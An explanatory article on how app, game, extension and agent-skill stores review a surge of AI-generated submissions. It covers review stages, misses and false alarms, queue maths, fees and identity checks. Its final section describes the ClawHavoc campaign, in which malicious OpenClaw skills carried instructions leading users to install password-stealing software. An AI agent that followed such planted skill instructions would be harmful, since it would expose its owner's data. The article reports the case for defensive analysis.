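# How app, game and extension stores review AI-generated software that arrives faster than people can inspect it

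## What store review checks and who does it

A store lists software by outside developers for users to install. The two best known, Apple's App Store and Google Play, each list about two million apps, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and Google. Stores commonly check a product before listing it and again when the developer changes it, and they do some monitoring in between. All of this is called review. It is mainly meant to keep out software that steals from, deceives or otherwise harms users, though much of the daily work concerns software that doesn't function.

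AI coding tools have strained store review because people with no training can now build a working program in a weekend. Apple said it had recently been handling 378,000 submissions a week, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026). Each new product or update counts as one submission, so the same app may go through review many times.

### Four kinds of store

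An iPhone app runs in a closed compartment, and Apple forbids it to read or write data outside it. This limits the damage a bad app can do even after it has passed review.

Game platforms include Steam, Valve's store for computer games, and the stores that Sony, Nintendo and Microsoft run for their consoles. They also include Roblox, where users build games with the company's own tools and other users play them inside the Roblox app.

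Extension marketplaces list small programs that add functions to a larger one. The Chrome Web Store serves Google's browser, and the VS Code Marketplace serves Microsoft's widely used code editor. Open VSX, run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation, serves other editors built on the same base. Because an extension runs inside the larger program, it can often reach sensitive data. A browser extension may be able to read every page its user opens, including passwords, and an editor extension can generally reach the same files as the editor.

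Skill hubs are the newest kind of store. An agent skill is an add-on for an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent follows using its own permissions. If the agent can read its owner's email, a skill can direct it to do so. ClawHub, the hub for the open-source agent OpenClaw, is the main example. Review has to cover the written instructions as well as any code, because a harmful skill may contain no code.

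### One app, from upload to first update

Suppose a teacher who has never programmed wants a budgeting app that photographs receipts, sends the pictures to an AI company's model to read the amounts, and sorts the household's spending. The teacher describes this to an AI tool, tries the result, and asks for changes until the app works. The teacher has not read the code and could not judge it. Making software this way, by describing it in ordinary language to an AI that writes the code, is called vibe coding. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back*.

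Before uploading anything, the teacher has to open a developer account, which involves identity checks and often a fee. For the app itself, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require an accurate description and screenshots, honest answers to age-rating questions, a link to a privacy policy, and a working login so that a reviewer can try every feature. Because the app sends receipts to an outside AI model, it must also tell users and get their explicit permission first.

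The first checks are automated. Google runs some before the developer submits, and these catch faults such as a broken privacy policy link or misuse of permissions. If a package fails Apple's technical requirements, Apple marks it "Invalid Binary", one of the statuses listed in its *App and submission statuses*. A package that meets them joins the queue as "Waiting for Review" and then moves to "In Review".

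Scanners and people share the next stage. A scanner is a program that inspects a submission using fixed rules, a trained classifier or a language model, and returns findings or a verdict. Apple and Google describe the division of labour differently. Apple promises in its guidelines that experts review every app and that apps are also scanned for malware. In *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), Apple adds that AI identifies malicious patterns, apps that resemble one another and suspicious changes in updates, so that reviewers can focus on them. Google starts with automated classifiers, which filter out violations at scale and pass certain doubtful cases to people. In February 2026 Google said that it runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and has built generative AI into the process to help its human reviewers. Neither company's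 account gives the time a person spends on a typical submission, so human review could be thorough or very brief.

At this point, the budgeting app may run into trouble because of who submits it, regardless of its code. Apple wants apps for "financial trading, investing, or money management" to come from the financial institution that performs the service. It also wants apps that require sensitive user information to come from a legal entity, not an individual developer. The wording doesn't make clear whether a receipt sorter counts as money management, so somebody has to decide.

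If Apple rejects the app, it names the guideline at issue, and the teacher can reply, change the app and resubmit, or appeal. If the app passes, the teacher releases it, Apple processes it within about a day, and users can install it. Pre-publication review covers every step before users can install the app.

In post-publication monitoring, stores scan live apps again, take reports from users and remove apps when the scans or reports turn up a problem. Google scans live apps as well as new ones, partly to find those that don't meet standards it has raised since they were published. According to Google's *Publish your app*, a "removed" app can return once the developer submits an update that complies with policy, but a "suspended" app can return only if the developer wins an appeal.

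A month later the teacher asks the AI tool to add bill reminders. The tool may rewrite far more of the program than the request suggests, and the teacher wouldn't notice. The new version goes through review again. Apple requires a specific description of the changes and rejects generic ones. But if a developer submits a bug fix for a live app and the reviewer finds some other breach, Apple's *App Review* allows the fix through and lets the developer correct the breach in the next submission, unless it raises a legal or safety concern.

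If the teacher had made a game for Steam, the steps would have been similar, but the review would have covered slightly different things. According to Valve's *Review Process*, Valve checks the store page and the build (the playable program) separately, each against its own checklist. Valve runs the game to see that it works as expected and does nothing harmful. The developer also fills in a questionnaire about the game's content, and the review team compares the answers with the build and the page, according to Valve's *Content Survey*.

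### What reviewers are looking for

Malware is software that attacks the user or the device by stealing passwords, spying, or hijacking the machine. The evidence is usually in the program's code or its behavior when it runs, although a skill can carry the same attack in its written instructions.

Scams are harder to find by inspecting code, because the code may do exactly what it appears to do. A budgeting app can trick people into an expensive subscription without malicious code, since the deception is in the offer. Some scam apps also change after they pass review, a tactic known as bait-and-switch. Apple describes puzzle and calculator apps that turned into tools for financial fraud this way.

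Software violates privacy rules when it collects, uses or shares personal data without proper permission. Many violations involve no bad intent. For example, the teacher's app would break the rules if it sent receipts to an AI company and nobody thought to tell the users. Apple cited privacy violations in over 443,000 rejections in 2025.

Unsafe content is material whose words or images harm or endanger people. Google's examples include hate speech, violence and child endangerment. Apple's rules also cover bad advice. For example, Apple accepts drug dosage calculators only from approved sources such as manufacturers, hospitals and pharmacies.

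The last class is copies and junk: imitations of existing apps, the same app submitted under several names, and apps that do almost nothing. Apple rejected more than 371,000 submissions in 2025 as copies, spam or otherwise misleading. The classes overlap. For example, a fake version of a well-known password manager is a copy, very likely a scam, and a serious privacy risk for anyone who types a password into it.

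Stores need to treat low-quality software and dangerous software differently, though both arrive in the same review queue. A budgeting app that crashes wastes a few minutes of its user's time, and its fault is obvious as soon as somebody opens it. A dangerous one can empty a bank account, and it may be polished because its maker wants people to trust it. For an ordinary breach of its rules, Apple explains the problem and works with the developer to fix it. For fraud, it closes the developer's account. Fraud was the reason for 192,702 of the 193,035 developer account terminations Apple made in 2025.

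Review seems to stop mostly ordinary problems rather than malicious software. Google says that only a tiny fraction of apps are harmful and that most policy violations are not malicious. Apple rejected 2,093,244 of 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, or 23%. Its transparency report sorts the rejections by section of the guidelines, with 1,354,418 under Performance and 151,159 under Safety, and counts some submissions under more than one section. The report's table doesn't give the number of dangerous submissions, because the sections aren't divided by type of harm. Performance covers viruses and hidden features as well as crashes and placeholder text, while privacy falls under Legal and copycats under Design.

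Junk software still harms safety because it takes up reviewers' time. Mendes (2026) reported in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that new App Store releases doubled in the first half of 2026, while downloads grew by just 2%. Many of the additional apps seem to have found few users, but each still needed a review.

### Misses and false alarms

A check for harm can pass a harmful submission, which is called a miss or false negative, or it can flag or block a harmless one, which is called a false alarm or false positive.

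| | The check passes it | The check flags or blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful submission** | Miss | Correct catch |
| **Harmless submission** | Correct pass | False alarm |

Store review sometimes approves scam apps and may also flag legitimate ones. *The App Store review process needs fixing* (Friedman, 2026) links to several scam apps that got past Apple, including a counterfeit of the password manager LastPass. The head of a small game studio told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple had flagged the studio's games as spam or copies because of generic gameplay or visual style. This is one developer's account, and developers whose games really are copies would presumably say the same.

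Rejection figures don't measure false alarms, because they include harmless apps that Apple was right to reject for quality faults, such as crashing on launch. Apple approved 387,087 submissions in 2025 after first rejecting them, but that total doesn't measure false alarms either, because it includes submissions whose developers fixed a real fault as well as those that reviewers misjudged.

Letting through less harmful software usually means rejecting more harmless software, because the two often look alike. For example, an Android budgeting app may ask to read the user's text messages so that it can log spending automatically from the bank's payment alerts. A thief's app asks for the same permission to intercept the codes that banks send to confirm transfers. A store that blocks every such request will stop the thieves, but also all the honest budgeting apps that use the feature. If it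 allows every request, it lets the thieves in. Between these extremes, a stricter rule stops more thieves but blocks more honest apps, and a store that expects serious harm from a miss will tend to accept more false alarms.

A store can sometimes reduce both errors by gathering better evidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era*, note that inspecting code without running it often produces false positives, while running an app leaves parts of its behaviour unseen. Checking one method's findings with the other helps, but takes more work per submission. Reviewers' time is also limited, and Friedman complains that checking a bug fix for a long-established app takes time away from catching the fake LastPass.

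### What "AI-generated" covers

The phrase covers very different ways of working. At one end, a professional programmer accepts an AI's suggestion for the rest of a line and reads it before moving on. Further along, the AI writes whole functions and the programmer reviews them. The teacher with the budgeting app has tested the app but read none of its code. At the far end, an agent writes the program, tests it and prepares the submission, and nobody reads any of it before it reaches the store.

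A store usually can't tell which of these it has received. A phone app store receives a finished package, which doesn't reliably record who or what wrote the source code, or whether anyone read it. The package may also be hard to read. Wu and colleagues describe how common development frameworks turn an app's logic into forms that are hard to analyze with standard tools, and how many developers deliberately scramble their code to protect it. A skill hub can read a skill's instructions as plain text, but the text doesn't show who or what wrote it either.

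Apple says it holds every app to the same standards "regardless of how it's built". But under one of its guidelines, it rejects apps made from a commercial template or app generation service unless the provider of the app's content submits them directly. That exception depends on who submits the app, and the teacher would qualify for it.

The method also affects review indirectly. Much of the process relies on developers' own statements about which data their software collects, where the data goes and what changed in the latest version. Apple holds developers responsible for everything in an app, including components by other companies. A programmer who wrote or read the code can describe the app from direct knowledge, but the teacher can only repeat the AI tool's description and may give Apple a false answer in good faith.

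## How many submissions arrive and what happens to the queue

Apple reviewed about 132,500 submissions a week in 2023, by its own count. Its yearly total rose to 7.7 million in 2024 and 9.1 million in 2025, when the weekly average was about 175,000. Over twelve weeks ending in October 2026, the weekly average was 378,000, nearly three times the 2023 level.

Much of this growth is only months old. An Apple spokesperson put the volume at more than 200,000 submissions a week in the spring of 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* (2026), so it may have nearly doubled in half a year. Part of that increase could be seasonal, because the later period includes September, when Apple normally releases a new version of the iPhone's operating system and many developers update their apps for it.

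### Submissions, new apps and listed apps

News reports often confuse three counts: apps listed in a store, apps listed for the first time, and submissions. Apple had 2,172,472 apps listed, according to its 2025 report. Submissions are far more numerous because they include every update and resubmission.

Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, reported that 235,800 new apps reached the App Store in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The count came from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app store activity. Mobilegamer.biz later described the 84% as a jump in submissions, but submissions far outnumber new apps.

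In 2025, Apple rejected over 1.2 million new-app submissions, and Sensor Tower estimated that nearly 600,000 new apps were released. Together these make about 1.8 million new-app submissions, a fifth of all submissions that year, so the rest were presumably updates. That is about three submissions for each new app released. These calculations are rough because they combine Apple's records with Sensor Tower's estimate and leave out approved apps that their developers never released.

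Apple also checks test versions that developers distribute through TestFlight, its service for trying apps before release. It blocked more than 2.5 million of these in 2025. That is more than the total number of App Store rejections that year, so the TestFlight checks must be in addition to the 9.1 million. Apple doesn't say how many test versions it checked in total.

The 2026 surge looks less extraordinary beside the App Store's past. New apps peaked at 890,000 a year in 2016, then fell to a low of about 420,000 in 2022, according to TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*. The first half of 2026 brought almost 560,000. Subtracting Tilley's first-quarter figure leaves about 324,000 for the second quarter, so the pace was still increasing. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* warns that Sensor Tower extrapolates from incomplete data. However, Demirer, Musolff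 and Yang (2026) assembled their own monthly series for several stores in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* and found a similar level for Apple.

The counts for Apple, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store appear below. The Steam figures are monthly averages calculated from SteamDB database totals reported in Notebookcheck's *Steam averages almost 70 new games a day in 2026* (2026).

| New products a month | Earlier | Latest |
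|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 (April 2026) |
| Google Play | about 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 (2026) |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 (2026) |
| Steam | about 1,540 (2024) | about 2,110 (to 20 August 2026) |

Steam releases were also growing long before AI coding tools existed. There were 4,648 in 2016, 18,478 in 2024 and 21,344 in 2025. By 20 August 2026 there had been 16,115 that year, a pace that would put 2026 about 19% above 2025. Valve's reviewers handle more submissions than these release counts show, because some games fail on the first attempt.

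### How much of the growth comes from AI

Stores usually can't tell how a product was made, so evidence on AI's share is indirect. Steam comes closest to a direct count, because Valve requires developers to disclose AI-generated content on a game's store page. For *Three years of AI on Steam*, a data analyst who writes as fragwyz checked all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. Monthly launches rose from about 1,030 to 1,320 for games without a disclosure and from about 13 to 530 for games with one. Games with a disclosure made up 64% of the increase, though other start and end dates give figures from 60% to 90%. By mid-2026, roughly one new game in three had a disclosure.

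The 64% figure can overstate how much of the growth AI caused. If a developer who would have released a game anyway now uses AI to draw the backgrounds, the game counts as flagged instead of unflagged, but the total number of games stays the same.

The flag also misses a lot of AI use, because it depends on developers to disclose it, and they mostly disclose artwork. Among the flagged games that flopped, 72% mentioned AI images or textures. A game whose code was written entirely by AI could carry no flag if its developer didn't disclose it. The flag doesn't distinguish a game with one AI-made painting from a game with AI-generated content throughout. Of the AI games with significant revenue, 22% added the flag after release, many around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its policy.

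Phone apps have no such flag, so the evidence that AI caused the increase comes from timing and from what users did. Demirer and colleagues date the start of widely used agentic coding tools, which write and edit code with little supervision, to February 2025. The number of new iPhone apps rose sharply over the following months, and a long decline on Google Play stopped. This timing suggests that the tools played a part but doesn't prove it, partly because some developers were writing apps to meet new demand for AI features.

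The evidence fits a fall in the cost of making apps better than a rise in demand, and AI tools are the obvious reason for such a fall. Higher demand should have raised downloads along with supply, but TechSpot reported that they grew by only about 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the total number of ratings each month's new iPhone apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat, while the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

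People may still want some of the additional apps, even if a smaller share of new apps attracts ratings. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings drops from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that reach ten ratings still grows by a third.

The same paper gives a reason to think that newcomers contribute more to the surge than busier professionals. It followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and estimated that adopting every generation of AI tool raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, but finished releases by only 30%. Releases grew less because testing, reviewing and publishing still took human effort. A 30% increase per developer can't double the number of new apps unless a great many people have started publishing for the first time. The comparison is inexact, since a GitHub release is often not an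 app and the tools have improved since the study, but TechSpot also attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience.

AI probably accounts for most of the growth in new apps since early 2025. The evidence is much weaker for submissions as a whole, because none of these sources counts updates. Sensor Tower's figures imply about 25,000 new apps a week in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 11,500 a week in 2025. If each new app took three submissions, the increase would add about 40,000 submissions a week, but Apple's weekly volume rose by about 200,000. The periods don't match exactly, but the difference is so large that updates and repeated attempts must account for most of it. AI may well be behind those too, since a developer with a coding agent can produce a new version in an afternoon or resubmit a rejected one within minutes.

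### Minutes per submission

Apple said in 2024 that a team of more than 500 experts evaluated every submission. Five hundred people working 40 hours a week have a total of 1.2 million minutes, and dividing that by the number of weekly submissions gives the average time available for each one.

| Period | Submissions a week | Minutes each, with 500 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 132,500 | 9.1 |
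| 2024 | 148,000 | 8.1 |
| 2025 | 175,000 | 6.9 |
| Spring 2026 | 200,000 | 6.0 |
| Twelve weeks to October 2026 | 378,000 | 3.2 |

The developer Jeff Johnson made a similar calculation from older figures and got less than ten minutes per submission. In *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month*, Johnson (2026) pointed out that this estimate is extremely generous to Apple, because it allows for no meetings, training, breaks or holidays. The reviewer also has to check the description, release notes and linked web pages in that time.

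Apple's current headcount is unknown, so the last row of the table is calculated from an old figure of 500 reviewers. To give each submission the nine minutes of 2023, Apple would have needed about 1,430 reviewers by October 2026. It may have hired some or all of the additional reviewers. In the spring, its spokesperson still maintained that a human has to review every submission, according to 9to5Mac.

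An average of 3.2 minutes could also reflect a sensible split of time between updates and new apps. If updates were four-fifths of submissions and took one minute each, reviewers would have about twelve minutes for each new app. A minute is plenty for an update that corrects a spelling mistake but not much for one that adds an undisclosed payment screen, so the arrangement depends on software that can distinguish between them.

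### How many submissions are waiting

Apple gave its average review time in October as 1.5 days. With that figure and the arrival rate, it is possible to estimate how many submissions are in the system at once. The rule is called Little's law, after John Little, who proved it in 1961:

items in the system = arrival rate × average time in the system

At 378,000 a week, 54,000 submissions arrive each day. Each spends an average of 1.5 days in the system, so about 81,000 are there at any moment. The law works because the 5.4 million submissions that arrive in 100 days spend a total of 8.1 million days in the system, which means an average of 81,000 are present each day.

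The law holds whatever order the store reviews submissions in, as long as the backlog isn't steadily growing. The review time must also run from submission to decision, so if Apple starts its clock later, the true number is above 81,000.

Apple's spokesperson also gave an average of 1.5 days in the spring, when Apple was receiving a little over half as many submissions. By the same law, about 43,000 submissions were in the system then. So by October Apple was issuing almost twice as many decisions with no increase in the average time. It could have done this with more reviewers, less human time on each submission or more automation, but it has confirmed only that it uses more automation.

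Most of the 81,000 are probably just waiting. Runway, which sells software for managing app releases, publishes average review times for its own customers. According to the app-building company Choicely, Runway's figures in late September 2026 were about 7 hours waiting for review and 2 hours 21 minutes in review. Even the time in review is far longer than the few minutes a person could spend on each submission, given the staffing numbers. Scanners may be running for some of that time, or the submission may be waiting for the next step.

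### Why waits climb so steeply

A store needs spare review capacity to clear a backlog, and that capacity shrinks as submissions grow. Suppose a store can review 60,000 submissions a day, 54,000 arrive, and a holiday leaves a backlog of 30,000. The store can do 6,000 extra reviews a day, so it clears the backlog in five days. If arrivals grow by 5%, to 56,700, the spare capacity falls to 3,300 and the same backlog takes about nine days. At 59,000 arrivals, 9% above the original level, it takes thirty days, six times as long as at first. Above 60,000, the store never catches up unless developers give up or it adds capacity.

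Chance has a similar effect even without holidays, because submissions arrive in clumps and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, a submission's average total time, including the wait, equals the average review time divided by the unused share of capacity. If reviews average ten minutes, the total averages 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 100 minutes at 90% busy and 1,000 minutes at 99%. A team of hundreds evens out most of this variation and can run closer to its limit, but waits then grow more suddenly as it nears that limit.

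If a store reviews some submissions ahead of others, the delay falls almost entirely on the rest. Suppose the same store, which receives 44,000 updates and 10,000 new apps each day, reviews all updates first. It can still review up to 16,000 new apps a day, which is more than enough. If updates rise by a quarter, to 55,000, the store still reviews them without noticeable delay, but it has capacity for only 5,000 new apps a day. That is half the number arriving, so the backlog of new apps grows by 5,000 every day.

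### Waits of weeks and an average of 1.5 days

Developers' accounts from 2026 seem to conflict with Apple's average. *App review needs a reboot* (Birchler, 2026) describes reviews that take anywhere from a couple of hours to a couple of weeks, with no way to predict which. One game company told Mobilegamer.biz that five of its apps had waited over a week at Apple after Google approved all of them within 24 hours. On Apple's own forum, a developer reported that their first game had been in the queue for nearly 12 days without the review starting (*First iOS release stuck in “Waiting for Review” since July 21, 2026*, 2026). Mac reviews had slowed down earlier in the year. Spencer Dailey, a developer quoted in *Mac App Store Review Times Increasing* (2026), said a typical Mac review took five days, three to five times as long as before.

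Both sides can be right. Apple says minor updates take 14 hours on average, and that some new apps take longer because they need more scrutiny. The following mix is invented, but it uses Apple's 14 hours and treats every update as a minor one:

| Out of 100 submissions | Average time | Days in total |
|---|---|---|
| 80 updates | 14 hours | 47 |
| 15 new apps | 2 days | 30 |
| 5 new apps | 14 days | 70 |
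| All 100 | about 1.5 days | 147 |

The average review time can be 1.5 days even if 5% of submissions take two weeks. At Apple's volume, that 5% would be almost 19,000 submissions a week, easily enough to fill a forum with complaints. Because they stay so long, they would also make up nearly half of the submissions in the system on a given day.

An average of 1.5 days means that no more than about 11% of submissions can take 14 days or longer, since a larger share would push the average above 1.5 days even if all the others took no time. The forum posts can't narrow this down further because developers whose apps clear overnight rarely post about it.

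The limited evidence on updates supports the split between new apps and updates. A mid-sized studio told Mobilegamer.biz that it had seen no change for updates to a game about five years old. *We Published 238 Apps*, from the app-conversion service webtoapp.design, found that the service's customers got faster reviews for updates than for new apps. Of 245 update submissions, 74.3% had a first response within 24 hours and 88.2% within 48. The public trackers also skew toward established apps, because a company that pays for release-management software most likely has one. This may explain why the developer who posted *How are the app reviews queued?* had an app waiting almost a week when a tracker showed less than a day.

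Rejections widen the gap further. A developer whose app goes through three reviews of three days each waits nine days, plus the time spent on fixes. If Apple averages over submissions, as its wording suggests, it counts this as three separate three-day reviews. Choicely notes that Apple publishes neither a median nor a separate time for new apps. Publishing a median for new apps could clear up much of the dispute.

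### How the stores have responded

Apple denied in the spring that review times were getting longer, and in May it said its review process had "seamlessly scaled". By October it was telling Mobilegamer.biz that, to keep pace, it had prioritized updates of existing apps, expanded automation, improved its detection of abuse, and added safeguards against repeated submissions with the same unresolved problems. Developers can also request a faster review, though one small studio said that even these requests often took three to five days.

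Reviewing updates first is easy to defend, because a live app may have a security hole or a crash that affects millions of people, while nobody yet depends on an unreleased app. But it means a longer wait for newcomers such as the teacher with the budgeting app, who has no earlier version on sale and may wait weeks to learn that a privacy notice is missing.

The limit on repeated submissions is meant to reduce the extra reviews that rejections create. Developers often resubmit a rejected app, and an AI tool can produce a "fixed" version that the developer has no means of checking. Each failed fix uses up another review. Blocking resubmissions that still have the same problem frees capacity without rushing reviewers, provided the original rejection was correct. A developer whose app Apple rejected by mistake has nothing to fix and could be blocked from resubmitting.

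Stores could also hire more reviewers, but Johnson doubts that this would do much for quality. Johnson thinks the number of hours available for review is a poor measure of effective curation, and gives Apple Arcade, Apple's subscription service for selected games, as an example of a truly curated service where nobody worries about scams. The objection is fair as far as scams are concerned, but more reviewers would still shorten the queue.

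Valve used to aim to review a game in three to five business days and now estimates up to twelve, according to Probably Game's *Dealing with Steam Delays*. Around 70% of the developers polled in Probably Game's community said the delays had affected their plans. Some now submit early to be safe, which brings more work forward into an already long queue. Steam's releases are running only about 19% above 2025, so the longest estimate has grown far faster than the number of games. A queue near its capacity would behave this way, although Valve's staffing and its number of submissions are not public. The load also comes in bursts. Steam had a record 720 releases in the last week of August 2026, about 50% more than in an average week that year, and 530 of them had fewer than ten player reviews when LevelUp's *More Than 700 New Games Debuted on Steam Last Week* (2026) reported the count.

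Long queues also occur outside phone and game stores. In April 2026, a user of Shopify's developer forum wrote in *App Under Review* (remy727, 2026) that a Shopify employee had said the wait was about 30 days for the company's store of add-ons for online shops.

Google Play seems to have avoided the problem so far. The studios that complained to Mobilegamer.biz about Apple said Google's review times had stayed mostly the same. One developer who submitted to both stores in July 2026 got the Android version approved in three to four days, while the iPhone version waited more than twelve, according to *Waiting for Review since July 30, 2026* (2026). One likely reason is that Google relies more on automated decisions. Another is that its submissions have risen less sharply. Demirer and colleagues counted over 120,000 new Android apps a month in mid-2020, twice the number in 2026, so the recent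 rise may only be filling capacity that Google already had. They caution that Google removes many more apps than other stores do, which makes its numbers harder to interpret.

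## Identity checks, fees and limits that act before review

A store can also shorten its queue by discouraging some submissions. Before a reviewer sees an app, the developer may have to prove their identity, pay a fee or spend two weeks testing. These requirements take little of the store's time and hinder people who submit in bulk under false names, but honest developers have to meet them too.

### Identity, fees and testing

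Google verifies developers so that there is "a real, accountable identity behind every app". Otherwise a banned developer could return under another name. In February 2026, Google said it would open verification that year to developers who distribute Android apps outside Google Play. Students and hobbyists would get a lighter account that limits how many devices their apps can reach. Steam's tax paperwork provides a similar check. Valve uses an outside service to verify each developer's tax information, which may take two to seven business days.

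Verifying a developer's identity makes a ban harder to evade, because a criminal who loses one identity has to steal, rent or borrow another, but it doesn't make the developer's apps safe.

Steam charges $100 for each new product, and the developer gets it back only once the product has brought in $1,000 of adjusted gross revenue, according to Valve's *Steam Direct Fee*. Valve chose that amount in 2017 after considering fees from $100 to $5,000. It wanted a fee low enough for beginners but high enough to discourage abuse, according to bit-tech's *Valve sets Steam Direct publishing fee*. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, Valve said it had chosen the lowest barrier it could and would look for other ways to make abuse less profitable. Apple instead charges about $100 for a year's membership, so a developer can submit more apps at no extra charge.

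Google Play requires new individual developers to test an app before they can apply to make it public. Under Google's *App testing requirements for new personal developer accounts*, anyone who opened a personal account after 13 November 2023 must find at least 12 testers who stay enrolled for 14 days in a row. In the application, the developer describes how easy it was to recruit testers, what they said and what changed as a result. Google usually decides within seven days. Google (2023) first announced a minimum of 20 testers. It lowered the number after independent developers complained, according to Android Authority.

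Google says the questions about the test help keep out low-quality apps, malware and fraud. The two-week wait slows down a criminal who has to start again after each ban. But 12 names on a test list are weak evidence that 12 people used the app, because a criminal can control all 12 accounts, and Testers Community's *Google Play Prism* offers to find testers for any developer for free. The rule also delays honest newcomers. It held up one of the releases in Caddora's *Seventeen store rejections in three months* (2026), a log kept by a solo developer who builds apps with AI coding tools.

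### Early checks and submission limits

Some checks give developers a chance to fix mistakes before they use up a review. Google now starts its checks in Android Studio, its programming tool for Android, which warns developers about policy problems as they write code. Apple's submission system refused one of Caddora's app names because another app already had it. Such checks do little against attackers, who can run them too and fix whatever they flag.

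Most submission limits restrict repetition and set no fixed number. Apple tells developers not to submit the same app under several identifiers. In June 2026 it also rewrote its rule against crowding into popular categories. According to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), Apple no longer accepts new dating, flashlight, wallpaper or simple timer apps, among others, unless they offer something meaningfully different. It calls some other kinds of app, such as drinking games, low-effort, and may end the membership of developers who keep submitting them. Apple also has safeguards against resubmitting an app with the same unresolved problem.

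In August 2026, Apple limited submissions to a program outside its app store, the bug bounty program that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, because of a flood of AI submissions (Washenko, 2026, *Apple caps bug bounty program due to deluge of AI submissions*).

### Who may submit a generated app

Apple's guideline 4.2.6 restricts who can submit template and generated apps. Apple tells the services that make these apps not to submit them on their clients' behalf.

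A service that makes apps for 500 restaurants can't upload them all from its own account. Either each restaurant joins Apple's program and submits its own app, or the service combines them into a single restaurant finder, which the guideline expressly allows. The first option lets Apple hold each restaurant accountable by ending its membership, and the second leaves Apple with one app to review instead of 500.

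Apple at first banned template apps outright, in June 2017, which hurt small businesses that couldn't afford to develop their own apps. It relaxed the ban that December after press attention and complaints from business owners, according to MacRumors (2017).

The scope of Apple's guideline 4.2.6, which restricts who can submit apps made with an app generation service, is still unclear. In a post on Apple's forum, *Guidelines 4.2.6 and 4.3*, a developer asked whether it covers a company that builds a separately branded version of its own booking software for each client. The clients don't use a build tool, so the company might not count as an app generation service. The rule limits vibe coding only weakly, because the person who describes the app to the AI usually submits it too.

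### When an attempt pays

An attacker who is after money has reason to submit an app when:

chance of approval × gain from an approved app > cost of building + cost of registering + cost of submitting

The store's review affects the left side, and the conditions of entry affect the right. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that review and ease of authorship together determine how hard it is to put a malicious skill in front of users.

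The following numbers are invented. Suppose the store approves 2% of an attacker's apps, and each approved app steals $10,000 before the store removes it. Each attempt then brings in $200 on average. Building an app costs $500 without AI and $30 with it, and registering and submitting cost $20.

| Situation | Cost of an attempt | Average profit | Approval rate at which the attacker breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
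| Without AI | $520 | −$320 | 5.2% |
| With AI | $50 | $150 | 0.5% |
| With AI and a $100 fee | $150 | $50 | 1.5% |
| With AI, the fee and a lost identity worth $150 | $300 | −$100 | 3.0% |

Without AI, the attacker would lose money even if the store approved one harmful app in 20. With AI, the store would have to approve fewer than one in 200 for the attacker to lose money. The fee alone isn't enough to deter the attacker in this example, so cheaper building means review has to be about ten times stricter, unless the store makes something else more expensive.

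The sooner a store closes an attacker's account, the more the lost identity adds to the cost of each attempt. If the attacker can make 100 attempts first, a $150 identity adds only $1.50 to each. If the store closes the account after the first clearly malicious submission, that attempt costs the attacker the full $150. A cap on submissions per account has a similar effect, because the attacker needs more accounts to make the same number of attempts.

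None of this deters an attacker with enough to gain. If an approved app could steal $100,000, even the $300 attempt would be profitable on average at an approval rate above 0.3%. Spies may not care about profit. Fees can also fail if the attacker pays with a stolen card, although Valve may withhold a product's revenue if somebody reverses the payment.

### The same fee for a hobbyist

Suppose the teacher spends $20 preparing a small game for Steam and expects it to earn $80 after the store's share. Without a fee, the teacher would make $60. With Steam's $100 fee, the teacher would lose $40 while the attacker in the table would still make $50, so the fee deters the teacher but not the attacker. Steam returns the fee after $1,000 of revenue, so a studio whose game sells well gets its $100 back, but the teacher's game will never earn that much.

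A fee therefore favors people who expect to make money, as thieves often do. Many hobbyists would pay $100 anyway, as they might for any other hobby, but someone who gives a game away earns no revenue to cover the fee.

Losing an identity is a better-targeted penalty, since an honest developer can keep using the same one for years. That holds only if the store doesn't punish honest developers by mistake. Google suspended one of Caddora's apps for deceptive behavior over an old screenshot, and a suspension counts as a strike against the developer's whole account.

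Valve introduced a $100 fee per game on Steam in 2017, yet yearly releases more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2025. In 2026, though, they were growing far more slowly than new App Store releases. The fee may explain part of that difference, but a game also tends to take more work than a simple app.

### ClawHavoc

ClawHub opened with almost none of these barriers. Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish a skill. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the age requirement was meant to slow abuse without blocking legitimate contributors.

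*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. The skills posed as software such as cryptocurrency tools and video summarizers. Their instructions told users to first install another program, which stole passwords. The security company Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

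Making another copy cost the attackers very little. Koi's list contains dozens of skills whose names differ only in a random ending. The instructions were 500–700 lines long, and Antiy thinks AI probably wrote them. ClawHub required no security review before publication, so approval was almost certain, and an attempt was profitable even if the skill was expected to steal only a few dollars.

Antiy eventually counted 1,184 malicious packages from twelve accounts. Two of the accounts had 677 and 390 packages, together 90% of the total. The one-week rule applied to accounts, so the wait averaged about 15 minutes per package for the busiest attacker and took no work. A $100 fee for each account would have cost the attackers $1,200. Charging it for each package would have cost them $118,400, but would also have kept out most people who share a skill for free.

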